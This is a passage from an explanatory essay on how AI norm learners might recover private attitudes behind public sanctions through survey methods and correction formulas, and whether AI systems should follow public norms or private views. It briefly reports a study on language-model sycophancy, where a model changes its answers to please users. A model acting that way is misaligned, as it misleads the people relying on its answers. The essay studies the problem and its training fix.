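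List experiments can also suggest a gap that doesn't exist, because people tend to undercount as a list gets longer. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) found that 84% of Russians told interviewers in June 2022 that they supported Vladimir Putin, while two list experiments put his support at 63% and 55%. That gap may not all be preference falsification, because the researchers found a similar one for Fidel Castro, whom they thought Russians had no reason to lie about. His support was 54% in the direct question, but 40% and 23% in the lists.

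Undercounting could therefore explain most or all of the apparent drop in Putin's support. Frye and colleagues think it more likely than not that he was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. A list experiment on an office norm needs a similar check, using a statement that nobody has reason to hide agreeing with, such as "I like the office coffee."

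### Letting a coin answer

Randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to keep each person's answer private. In one common version, each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. The interviewer can't tell whether a "yes" came from the coin. If 65% say yes, the coin accounts for 50 points. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is 15/50, or 30%.

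Because only half the answers contain information, any error in the 65% doubles in the estimate. With 1,000 respondents the margin is 6 points, half that of the list experiment above. The main weakness is that the method relies on people following the instructions. If one in ten of those who toss heads are too reluctant to say "yes", a true share of 30% will produce 60% "yes" answers and an estimate of 20%.

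Researchers can rarely check such methods against the truth, but a referendum gave Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, a chance to do so. In 2011 Mississippi voted on an anti-abortion amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted no. The researchers later telephoned 2,655 people who had voted, in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong:

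| | "No" vote | No answer or "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | 19% |
| List experiment | 44% | 2% |
| Randomised response | 63% | 13% |
| Official result | 65% | |

Randomised response came very close to the official result. The list experiment did little better than the direct question, and its 95% interval, though wide (31% to 57%), did not include the official result. A third indirect method, the endorsement experiment, also did fairly well. Some respondents rated the governor after a reminder that he had campaigned for the amendment, and others rated him without it.

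The success of randomised response is a little puzzling. In this survey, people who tossed heads were told to say "yes", so anyone who said "no" revealed a vote against the amendment, which was the answer people seemed to be hiding. Some respondents also misunderstood or ignored the instructions. About 8% answered "no" to a practice question that all of them, as voters, should have answered with "yes". When Rosenfeld and colleagues allowed for people who hadn't tossed the coin, their estimate fell from 63% to 55%, which was still much better than the estimate from the direct question.

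Individual errors can also cancel out and leave a correct total. To look for such errors, Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, recruited 6,505 people for an online survey in which respondents could win $2 by lying about a die roll. In one version, the researchers recorded the rolls, so they knew who had cheated. They then asked people whether they had been honest, either directly or with one of three kinds of randomised response.

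None of the three methods worked better overall than asking directly. The coin-style method and a close relative did not reduce lying compared with the direct question. The third, the crosswise model, asks only whether a person's answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same or different. Fewer cheats denied cheating under this method, but it also classed some honest players as cheats. Careless answers are one possible reason, since random answers in this design pull the estimate towards 50%.

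The two studies may have reached different results because the Mississippi voters spoke to an interviewer, while the dice players filled in an anonymous web form, where a coin adds little privacy. Designers of a norm learner should probably start with an anonymous web form and use randomised response where people have to give their answers to another person.

### Asking about everyone else

Researchers can measure both private attitudes and perceived norms by asking people what they think and what they suppose others think, as the climate and Princeton surveys did. The second question is usually less awkward, because an employee can say that her colleagues disapprove without revealing her own view. But she has no particular reason to think hard about her answer.

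The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised a method in which respondents rate how socially appropriate an action is, from very inappropriate to very appropriate, and earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one in their group. Respondents do best if they ignore their own opinion and predict everyone else's answer.

An employee who doesn't mind early departures but thinks 62 of her colleagues do would answer "inappropriate" to earn the bonus for matching the most common answer. If most of her colleagues reason the same way, "inappropriate" becomes the most common answer and they all collect the bonus, although 70% of them privately see nothing wrong with leaving early. The method measures the perceived norm well, though people may match on something other than the norm, such as the wording of the staff handbook. It doesn't measure private disagreement, so researchers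 have to add an anonymous question about each person's own view, with no bonus for matching.

### Paying for honesty

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) uses the same two questions but rewards a different kind of answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, point out that rewarding the most popular answer encourages people to lie if they think they are in the minority. The truth serum instead rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than respondents predicted. A person who gives answer *k* scores

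log(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x̄*ⱼ log(*y*ⱼ / *x̄*ⱼ).

Here *x̄*ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer *k*, and *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second part, weighted by α, scores the person's own predictions, *y*ⱼ, for all possible answers. It is zero if the predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

The argument that an honest answer will be surprisingly common assumes that people treat their own opinion as a clue to other people's. In the office, the thirty who disapprove guess that 72% of their colleagues do too, while the seventy who don't mind guess that 62% disapprove. One of the seventy who knows that the two groups guess differently would expect 38% of the office to say they don't mind. She would also expect those who disapprove to predict only 28%, which would bring the geometric mean of all predictions down to about 31%. She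 would therefore expect "I don't mind" to be more common than predicted and to score about 0.19, while pretending to disapprove would score −0.09.

A colleague who does disapprove expects about 0.04 for answering honestly and −0.09 for lying. Each of them expects to do best by telling the truth, provided others do too.

If everyone is honest, "I don't mind" is twice as common as predicted and scores 0.70, while "I disapprove" scores −0.77. The method thus rewards the seventy because the office underestimated how common their opinion was, but it also penalises the thirty for being honest. If the survey displayed the scores or repeated the question, the thirty would learn that lying would raise their scores. Designers should therefore hide the scores until the survey is over.

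The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these assumptions exactly. They also note that honesty is only one possible equilibrium. A community used to pretending in public might keep pretending in the survey. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the method needs a large pool of respondents, which many offices don't have.

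Experiments suggest that truth-serum scoring makes people somewhat more honest. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, including 24 that didn't exist. Some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Those who competed for a $25 bonus based on truth-serum scores claimed fewer of the fake items than the others, and roughly as many of the real ones as a control group without the 10-cent reward.

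*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger test in which 3,854 people reported five coin tosses and were paid a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. Tails made up 43% of reports in the control group and 47% in the truth-serum group, so the method removed a little over half of the distortion.

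But some of the formula's effect on honesty may come from telling people that it can detect the truth. Frank and colleagues warned participants that an algorithm would judge their truthfulness, without explaining how it worked. In a dice version of the experiment, people who could see the scores reported individual rolls about as honestly as people who had only read the warning. However, Weaver and Prelec found that people who received truth-serum payments without an explanation gradually claimed to recognize fewer fake items, which suggests that they were responding to the payments.

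Surveys of what people would pay for things also give mixed evidence. Weaver and Prelec found that the method eliminated the usual exaggeration about contributing to a public good. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes another study in which the method did so for only one of the goods tested. Participants in these experiments had no boss to fear. An employee who thinks an honest answer could lose her a promotion won't give one for $25, so a workplace survey still has to be anonymous.

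### Comparing public and anonymous sanctions

Surveys measure attitudes but don't by themselves show who is sanctioning insincerely. The wine study showed this by comparing the grades participants announced with the grades they gave anonymously. An online forum could do something similar by hiding critics' names on a random half of its posts. If anonymity stopped every false enforcer and changed nothing else, the fall in criticism would equal the amount of false enforcement. In Brook, the invented office where most critics are insincere, criticism would fall by 32 points.

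Anonymity will probably change the behaviour of sincere critics too. Some people who disapprove in silence will speak up once the target can't retaliate, while others will stop bothering because an anonymous rebuke earns them no credit. Jordan and Kteily found that an audience made people more willing to sign petitions, perhaps including ones they really supported.

These effects can hide false enforcement or make it appear where there is none. Suppose that 35 of every 100 onlookers criticise a behaviour in public, 20 sincerely and 15 as false enforcers. If anonymity silences the 15 false enforcers and emboldens 15 quiet disapprovers, the total stays at 35 and the false enforcement goes unnoticed. Now suppose all 35 are sincere, but 15 of them don't bother to criticise when nobody is watching. The total falls to 20, which wrongly suggests that 15 were false enforcers.

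A better design would require everyone to respond. In the wine study, all the participants had to give grades, so anonymity could change their grades but not whether they responded. The forum could show a post to a random sample of members and ask each one to approve, disapprove or say that they don't mind. Names would be visible for half the sample. If disapproval were lower in the anonymous half, more people must be feigning disapproval than hiding it. Names in that half would also have to be hidden from the post's author. On X, authors could still see who liked their posts after the change that Chuai and colleagues studied.

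### Correcting the estimate

If an anonymous survey already measures private disapproval, why correct the sanctions at all? The reason is that a survey covers a few behaviours in one week, while a norm learner may observe hundreds of behaviours all year. The survey can show how sanctions relate to attitudes in this community, and the learner can then apply that relationship where nobody has run a survey. The formula is the one derived earlier,

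*r* = (*p* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀),

where *r* is the share who privately disapprove and *p* is the share of onlookers who sanction. The rates *s*₁ and *s*₀ are how often people sanction if they do and don't disapprove.

Randomised response is a special case of this formula in which the researchers choose the rates. The coin sets *s*₀ at 0.5 and *s*₁ at 1, so 65% "yes" answers give (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 30%. In a community, nobody sets the rates, so the designers have to estimate them.

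Suppose a large company anonymously asks 400 employees whether they disapprove of leaving at five, and whether they criticised the last colleague they saw do it:

| | Criticised | Did not | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapprove (160) | 96 | 64 | *s*₁ = 0.6 |
| Don't mind (240) | 24 | 216 | *s*₀ = 0.1 |

The learner later observes that 35% of onlookers criticise colleagues who take long lunches. The formula gives (0.35 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.5, so the learner estimates that 50% privately disapprove.

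Dividing by *s*₁ − *s*₀ magnifies any error in *p*. Here the difference is 0.5, so errors double. If the true value of *p* is 37% instead of 35%, the estimate should be 54% instead of 50%. If the difference were 0.1, errors would grow tenfold, and the same two-point mistake would shift the estimate by 20 points.

Errors in the two rates matter as well. With 1,000 independent observations of long lunches and the survey above, the 95% margin on *r* is about 10 points. If the survey had instead found rates of 0.4 and 0.3, the same amount of data would give a margin of more than 50 points, because sanctions contain almost no information about private attitudes when people sanction at nearly the same rate whatever they think. The learner should then report *r* as unknown.

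The formula still works if *s*₁ is smaller than *s*₀, as it was after the cascade in the Emperor's Dilemma, where only the true believers had stopped enforcing. A high *p* then correctly implies a low *r*. The formula can also give impossible results, such as a private disapproval of −10% if only 5% of onlookers criticise colleagues who wear headphones. Sampling error could explain a result slightly below zero, but one far below zero means that people sanction headphones at different rates from early departures.

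The main danger is that the correction applies rates measured for one behaviour to others, where the rates may differ. People may freely criticise long lunches but say nothing about a colleague's drinking. Designers should therefore measure the rates for several behaviours, then test the correction on a few more for which they also have survey results. They should repeat the survey from time to time, since the rates can change even if attitudes don't.

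The survey also relies on people remembering and admitting whom they criticised. Matching answers to the company's message log would be more accurate, but it would remove the anonymity that makes people honest. Researchers could instead use randomised response separately for people the log shows to be critics and for everyone else. In the example, they would find that about 80% of critics and 23% of the others disapprove. From those figures and the number of critics, they could calculate both rates without knowing what any individual thinks. List experiments could work the same way, since *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) notes that they too measure a sensitive view only for a group. Either method would need many more respondents than a direct question.

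### Simpler designs

Some corrections need less information. This is how they would perform in the original office, where 30% privately disapprove and 36 of the 40 comments are critical:

| Design | Estimated private disapproval |
|---|---|
| Count comments | 90% |
| Count each speaker once | 75% |
| Weight speakers by how often people like them speak | 56% |
| Apply the formula with the true rates | 30% |
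| Ask 20 random employees anonymously | 30% on average, give or take 18 points |

Weighting for participation gives more weight to speakers from groups that seldom speak. The 56% estimate assumes the designers somehow know that 27% of those who disapprove comment, compared with 11% of the rest. Each of the 12 critics then stands for 3.75 people and each of the 4 defenders for 8.75, which gives 45 people who disapprove and 35 who don't. The estimate is still far too high because the weighting counts the four false enforcers as people who disapprove.

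Real designers would know less than this. They might know a speaker's department or age, but those may have little to do with who is hiding an opinion. In Mississippi, weighting the direct answers by age, gender, party and county made little difference to their error. Weighting is worth doing when one group comments far more than another, such as sales staff more than engineers, but it can't correct for social pressure within each group.

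The learner could also report sanctions and private attitudes separately instead of combining them into a single estimate of "the norm". For example, it could report that most comments on leaving at five are critical, and that 30% of employees disapproved of it in an anonymous poll in March. This requires no assumption about how sanctions relate to attitudes, and readers can see the gap between them. It works only for behaviours that somebody has polled, and polls go out of date, so the learner should give each poll's date and size. Where there is no poll, it should report that private attitudes are unknown rather than guess them from comments.

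The learner could also poll members when it suspects a gap between public sanctions and private views. Reasonable triggers include a norm that only a few people ever enforce, public and anonymous reactions that differ, or a decision where a mistake would do serious harm. The poll can be small. If 30% of the office disapproves, the chance that most of a random sample of 20 disapproves is below 2%. Twenty honest answers could therefore cast serious doubt on the 90% figure, though they couldn't distinguish 30% from 40%. The sample has to be random because volunteers may be the same people who write the comments.

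For most communities, this is probably the best place to start. It needs the fewest assumptions, and its results can later supply the rates for the formula if the learner has too many behaviours to ask about.

Communities might also reduce the distortion at its source, which would leave a learner less to correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that online communities should give positive feedback to posts that express diverse views and make their moderation more transparent. They base these suggestions on their survey of Reddit users and have not tested them.

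### What has been tried in AI systems

Most of these designs are proposals. The Classifier Norm Model, ValueScope and the other norm learners discussed so far don't estimate *s*₀ and *s*₁, and none polls members about a suspected gap. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples of both. This is a more flexible version of the same correction, but they did not apply it to a community's sanctions. Chupilkin did use list experiments, but to study language models' own hidden attitudes.

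*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested the truth serum directly in AI training, though for a different purpose. The aim was to stop a language model from changing its answers to please users. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times while a user presses a particular view. In each response, it also predicts how its other responses will divide between true and false. The training rewards each response by its truth-serum score, so it needs no correct answers from outside.

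The share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. A simpler scoring rule that requires no predictions had a similar effect. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the higher scores for rarer answers, rather than the theory about honest equilibria, explain the improvement.

The "community" in this experiment consists of one model's responses, so the private opinion recovered is the model's. The training might make a norm learner less likely to echo whoever speaks most forcefully, but it would give the learner no new information about what people think. The learner would have to ask the people in the community the two questions to get that information.

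The berry game would allow an easy first test of the correction formula because its designers know every agent's tastes. They could reveal a few agents' tastes to a learner, let it estimate the two rates, and check how well it infers the other agents' tastes from their shots.

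## Should an AI system follow the public norm or private attitudes?

Suppose the correction works, and a norm learner in the original office correctly identifies that most comments on early departures are critical, that employees think 65 of their colleagues disapprove, and that only 30 do. An employee asks it whether she can leave at five. Which of these facts the system should act on depends partly on what a norm is, and more on what people are using the system for, so better measurement can't settle the choice.

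### Two definitions of a norm

Bicchieri's *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) argues that norms exist only while people collectively believe in them. She imagines the last person on earth coming across a broken chair. The chair would still exist, but truth-telling would no longer be a norm, because nobody would be left to expect it. On her account, people prefer to follow a norm as long as they expect enough others to follow it and to want them to follow it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls the first expectation empirical and the second normative, and the normative expectation can be false.

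The philosophers Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood argue in their 2013 book *Explaining Norms* that a principle is a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that match it, and a significant proportion know this. Henderson (2014), in *Book Review*, lists the attitudes that count, which include judging that people ought to follow the principle and being disposed to react against those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that these must be genuine first-person commitments, so predicting that a colleague will disapprove isn't enough.

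The office's rule against leaving at five is a norm by Bicchieri's definition, provided that the seventy would rather stay than defy what they think everyone expects. On the other definition, the answer depends on what "a significant proportion" means. The office arguably has the norm if 30 in 100 is enough, but not if it takes a majority.

The two accounts clearly disagree if we change the example a little. Suppose the thirty retire, and their replacements don't mind early departures either. Nobody notices the change, so people go on staying until six and the four false enforcers go on criticising. Bicchieri would still count this as a norm, as would Leibo and colleagues, who define norms by sanctions. Brennan and his co-authors would not, because nobody holds the matching attitude and so nobody can *know* that others hold it.

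In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless argues against defining norms by individuals' attitudes and preferences at all, so philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition soon. A designer doesn't have to wait for them, because none of these definitions makes a norm worth following. Henderson notes that for Brennan and his co-authors a norm may be "simply awful". Even if the changed office has no norm in their sense, the four critics will still object when someone leaves at five.

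### The case for the public norm

When an AI system breaks a norm, its user suffers the consequences. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, give the example of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers and keep the arrows warm, although neither seems to make an arrow work better. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A system that learned only what makes an arrow work might skip smoking the feathers and choose brightly coloured ones. One Awá man does use bright feathers, and makes his arrows unusually long. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

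Nothing suggests that Awá men privately dislike their rules, but a rebuke can hurt just as much when the critic doesn't mean it. That is a good reason for a system to know the public norm and warn people about it, but a weaker reason to make them comply, since some people would rather put up with the criticism.

A second argument is that norms help people coordinate. Suppose two colleagues share a phone line that is open until six. Each ranks the outcomes the same way, from best to worst: leaving while the other stays, both staying, both leaving, and staying alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by leaving whatever the other does, so both leave and nobody answers the phone. In Bicchieri's account, a norm of cooperation changes how people rank the outcomes. Both staying becomes the best outcome, and leaving while the other stays drops to third. Each colleague will now stay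 if she expects the other to. A system that considered only their wish to go home could undo an arrangement that serves them well.

Some norms, however, coordinate nothing, such as staying until six when the phone line closes at five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms are inefficient or harmful, and that inefficiency alone doesn't make them disappear. Leibo and colleagues argue more broadly that societies hold together through shared ways of resolving conflict rather than shared aims. On this view, a system that looked behind public standards for people's "real" values might impose one group's values on another. But they accept that the same mechanisms can stabilise bad behaviour, so a system would still have to work out what a particular norm does.

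A third argument is that people may sincerely support a standard that restrains their own impulses. Brennan and his co-authors imagine a people, the Moldovans, most of whom think it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools. Most of them do it anyway, feel guilty and hide it. A system that learned from their secret behaviour would miss a standard they hold. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered and notes that it is unclear which layer should have authority.

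This is a useful warning about how to measure private attitudes, but it doesn't justify a norm that people reject on reflection. The Moldovans privately condemn what they do, whereas the seventy see nothing wrong with leaving at five. A poll should therefore ask employees whether people ought to stay until six, not just whether they would like to go home.

### What pointless rules are good for

A rule may be useful even if it coordinates nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, however much it means to the people who follow it. "Important" rules, such as speed limits, do bring that benefit. People often can't be sure that others will defend the important rules, but they can find out without losing much by watching what happens when someone breaks a silly one.

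Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea with simulated groups of 100 agents, some of which always punish violations and some of which never do. Agents meet in pairs, one as the potential victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points, but still learns whether the bystander punishes. Agents can leave the group for good at any time. If we ignore the small loss from punishing, agents do better to stay only if more than half the members are punishers.

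In one test, 60% of the agents were punishers, so staying in the group was worthwhile. The agents' own estimate was also 60%, but they held it only as firmly as if they had seen two earlier meetings instead of fifty. One meeting with a non-punisher would lower such an agent's estimate to 40%, but would lower it only to 59% if the agent had seen fifty. Silly rules let agents see many more bystanders without risking a loss each time. When nine in ten rules were silly and punishers lost little by punishing, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often and lost most of their members.

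In another test, only 40% of agents were punishers, so agents did better to leave their group. Groups with many silly rules broke up faster because their members learned this sooner.

The benefit of silly rules depends on punishers losing little by enforcing them. Punishers give up a small number of points at each meeting to show that they are punishers. If nine in ten rules are silly, they do this about ten times for every important interaction. At 0.02 points each time, they lose 0.2, which equals a victim's average gain from an important interaction when 60% are punishers (0.6 − 0.4). When punishers lost this much and agents were already fairly sure how many punishers there were, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) later extended the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement, with the result stated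 in its title.

This argument strongly supports having some rules that are easy to follow, but it gives little reason to keep any particular one. Staying until six takes an hour a day from each of the seventy, and a dress code could reveal just as well who is prepared to object. False enforcement would also make the evidence less reliable. In the simulation, an agent that punishes violations of silly rules also punishes violations of important ones. A colleague who criticises early leavers only to look committed may say nothing when a manager ignores a safety rule.

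### The case for private attitudes

The simplest objection to the public norm is that it makes people worse off. Merdes defines unpopular norms as ones that persist against the interest of the people subject to them, without external coercion. If all seventy would otherwise go home at five, the rule keeps them at work for a combined 350 extra hours in a five-day week. Unless the extra hour is useful, they gain only the approval of the thirty and the pretended approval of some colleagues.

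They haven't consented to the rule either. They stay until six because they fear what others will think, so their staying isn't a sign of agreement. Nobody formally agrees to most social norms, but most people would probably agree to queueing if asked in private, while the seventy would not agree to the six o'clock rule.

A rule that survives by mistake also has little authority. Bicchieri argues that people tend to assume that whatever is usual must be right and so feel entitled to expect it of others, but she thinks these supposed rights and obligations rest on nothing deeper than habit. If she is right, this applies to every social norm. But an office rule based on pluralistic ignorance has a further weakness, because people's reason for following it is largely false. For example, an employee may stay late out of respect for feelings that her colleagues mostly don't have.

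Brennan and his co-authors think the core function of norms is to make people accountable, by giving others a recognised right to determine how one ought to behave. (Henderson finds this puzzling, and compares it to saying that the function of cars is automotive transportation.) In the office where the thirty have retired, everyone would recognise that their colleagues have this right, though none of them sincerely wants the rule.

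The argument from error doesn't apply to every disliked norm. If everyone knows that only the head of department minds when the norm is broken, nobody is mistaken, and the complaint is about the head's power.

Private attitudes are also an imperfect guide to what is good for people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take everything into account, including morality. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, without thinking that such a model should exist. People's preferences also adapt to their circumstances, including oppressive ones. An employee who has only ever worked long hours may sincerely approve of them, so even a secret ballot can record approval that the norm itself produced.

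### When the private attitude is worse

Sometimes people hide attitudes that a system shouldn't act on. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported a sharp contrast between widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States and the tolerant behaviour he witnessed. Ross and Wang describe how some Americans concealed nativist, anti-feminist and anti-diversity opinions before Donald Trump's first election victory. The result indicated that more people shared these opinions than they had supposed, so they could express them openly. A system that had acted on private attitudes would have treated people worse than the public norm allowed.

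Private attitudes can also be more tolerant than the perceived norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A rental system that followed the perceived norm might have turned such couples away, while one that followed private attitudes would have accepted them. Neither always following the public norm nor always following private attitudes would treat both the couples and the Chinese Americans fairly.

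The answer depends on whom the norm restrains and whom it protects. The rule against leaving at five restrains the seventy and mostly protects others from mild annoyance. A norm of tolerance restrains prejudiced people and protects those they would otherwise harm. The people it protects may be a small minority in a poll of private attitudes, or missing from it. Their consent and welfare count too, so the case for following private attitudes, properly understood, does not justify doing whatever the majority privately wants.

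Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a similar problem with training data. If most labellers don't notice antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their pooled judgements will almost certainly cause harm. The remedies they discuss include choosing labellers from among the people most directly harmed and letting the strongest objection decide.

### Standards that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think each AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on, rather than existing norms as such or the sum of people's preferences. The more demanding versions of this view, which draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, require designers to be able to justify those standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Where no real agreement exists, a system could follow the standards that people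 would agree on if they bargained.

This handles the earlier cases fairly well. The seventy could reasonably reject a rule that takes an hour of their day to spare others some irritation. The thirty would find it harder to reject a rule that lets people leave at five once someone has agreed to cover the phones. Tenants could reasonably reject a rule that lets landlords exclude them because of their ancestry, even if every landlord privately favoured it.

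*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) adds that everyday rules can be thought of as stored results of such bargaining, which a system can revise when circumstances change. A sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may serve no purpose once the emergency is over. If the office adopted its hours because overseas clients used to call at half past five, the agreement behind the rule may no longer hold.

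It is hard to know what people would agree on. The thirty may insist that their objection is reasonable, but in an imaginary negotiation the designers in effect decide whether it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that disagreement is dangerous mainly where a system imposes serious burdens on others. Where it doesn't, people can each use a system that follows their own goals. They also expect people to agree more easily on a limited set of norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That is plausible for safety standards, but less so for office manners, where disagreements may last for years.

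The agreement-based approach still needs a measure of private attitudes, because an imaginary negotiation also requires accurate information about the people in it. If a system inferred the office's views from its comments, nine in ten of the imagined negotiators would condemn early departures. The approach uses private attitudes as evidence of what people could accept, which fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that preferences are information about people's values and not the target itself. A real negotiation could also misrepresent employees' views if the head of department is in the room, so employees should be able to state them anonymously before bargaining starts.

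### Predicting, advising and enforcing

A system that only predicts reactions should use the public norm. Bicchieri reports that people's behaviour is more reliably linked to what they think their group believes than to their own beliefs. *Norms* (2025), a handbook chapter on moral psychology, treats sensitivity to other people's beliefs and attitudes as a core feature of norms. To predict whether colleagues will stay until six, a system therefore needs to know that they think 65 people disapprove, and to predict criticism, it needs to know who criticises. Private attitudes become more useful when people can act unobserved, as in a secret ballot.

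Such a system should also be careful about applying one community's rules to another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that silly rules can vary for no reason, while important ones usually vary only for some cause. A system that has learned one office's working hours knows little about the hours next door, but it can safely assume that both offices object to theft. The system should also word its advice carefully, because "leaving at five is unacceptable" sounds like a moral judgement that most of the office doesn't share, whereas "some colleagues will probably criticise you" is a prediction.

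An adviser should usually give the user both kinds of information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't presume to know what a person values, helps her make an informed choice and respects other people. The assistant could tell the employee that about one colleague in eight criticises early departures, and that only 30% disapproved in an anonymous poll. She may decide to go home, or she may be hoping for a promotion and decide to stay. If the assistant mentioned only the criticism, it would leave her with the same false impression as everyone else. (Giving many employees this advice could change the norm itself.)

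An adviser also needs to know which rules matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system may treat every rule it sees people enforce as equally important. This works well enough until someone can't follow them all. If the employee's child is ill, the assistant should help her find someone to cover the phones and disregard how her empty desk looks.

An AI system should refuse a landlord who asks for a discreet way to reject foreign tenants, even if other landlords privately feel the same. The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe might refuse to help a user harm others directly.

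Enforcing a norm on other people requires the most justification. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when people use AI systems to exercise power over others, the standards must be legitimate as well as fair. A record of past sanctions can't establish either. A system that reported every early departure because employees had often criticised colleagues for leaving early would punish people under a rule that most of the office rejects. Before a system enforces a norm, its designers should have evidence that the people subject to it accept it, or a good reason to enforce it anyway. Protecting tenants from discrimination is such a reason, even if most landlords would privately prefer to discriminate.

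When the evidence is unclear, it is usually safer for an AI system not to enforce a norm. If employees want the rule, they can still enforce it themselves, but if they don't, a system that enforces it makes the rule harder for them to escape. The exception is a norm that protects people from serious harm when they can't easily protect themselves.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether AI systems should help enforce silly rules. If many systems ignore them, people may have fewer chances to see whether others will enforce the important rules. But if systems enforce them, people may start to treat arbitrary customs as fixed, and enforcement may reveal less about what other people are willing to do.

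Designers must also decide how much discretion an enforcing system should have. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses Anthropic's constitution for its models, which contrasts clear rules with judgement. Rules are predictable and easy to check but can work badly when followed rigidly, whereas judgement can adapt to new situations. A fixed instruction to report anyone who leaves before six would remain in force even after everyone who supported it had retired. A system using its own judgement might detect the change, but it might also misjudge what employees think, and they couldn't be sure what it would punish. A reasonable compromise is to let the system enforce only written rules and have employees vote on them by secret ballot every year.

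## What happens when a system acts on a disliked norm or reveals the dislike?

Suppose the office installs an assistant that has learned from employees' comments that leaving at five is unacceptable. It reminds early leavers of the hours. In 2023, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology warned of this kind of problem for robots that follow social norms. If designers ask a community which norms a robot should follow, 80% may choose a norm, many of them only because they think everyone else wants it. The robot will then follow a norm that many members dislike. A robot that learns by watching people can make the same mistake, since people also comply with norms they don't support.

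Once the robot follows the norm, its behaviour becomes false evidence that the norm is popular. People who dislike the norm feel more alone and have less reason to tell one another about their dislike, so the community finds it harder to drop the norm. The two philosophers also point out that when someone breaks a norm, a robot can't tell whether the person is being rude or is the first of many to abandon it. A robot that adapts slowly may keep alive a norm that people are giving up, while one that adapts quickly may drop a norm they want to keep.

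The argument draws on research about people, not on tests of robots, so it doesn't establish how much anyone would infer from a machine's reminder. That probably depends on where people think the rule came from. An employee who believes her manager wrote it learns only about the manager from the reminder. But if she believes the assistant learned the rule from her colleagues, she may take the reminder as a summary of the whole office's opinion and give it more weight than one colleague's remark.

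Among other remedies, the philosophers suggest using focus groups to ask people whether they truly endorse a norm. But people may feign support in a focus group too, so a secret ballot should come first.

### From a learned norm to new data

The assistant's reminders can also change the data it learns from later. In the original month, 36 of the office's 40 comments were critical. Suppose that next month private disapproval is still 30%, but the assistant posts 20 reminders in the same channel and two of the four people who used to defend early leavers stop commenting. Then 56 of 58 comments (97%) are critical. If the designers exclude the assistant's reminders, the figure is still 95% (36 of 38), because the two defenders' comments are still missing.

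Good evidence supports parts of this loop. The berry game simulated a complete version of it, since the punishments that its classifiers encouraged became the classifiers' new training data. But its agents had no beliefs about one another's tastes, so the game can't show whether a machine's enforcement would mislead people about their neighbours.

Radkani and colleagues found that people draw conclusions about an act from seeing someone punish it, although the punishers in their scenarios weren't AI systems. The evidence for the next step, that people who feel outnumbered keep quiet, is mainly what Reddit users said they would do.

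Enforcement might even change private attitudes. Schroeder and Prentice describe an earlier Princeton study in which male students' own attitudes to drinking moved over time towards those they wrongly attributed to the average student. If the assistant had this effect, a later secret ballot would show more support for the six o'clock rule, and the assistant would seem to have been right all along. In Schroeder and Prentice's own study, however, male students mostly revised their view of the average student towards their own attitude.

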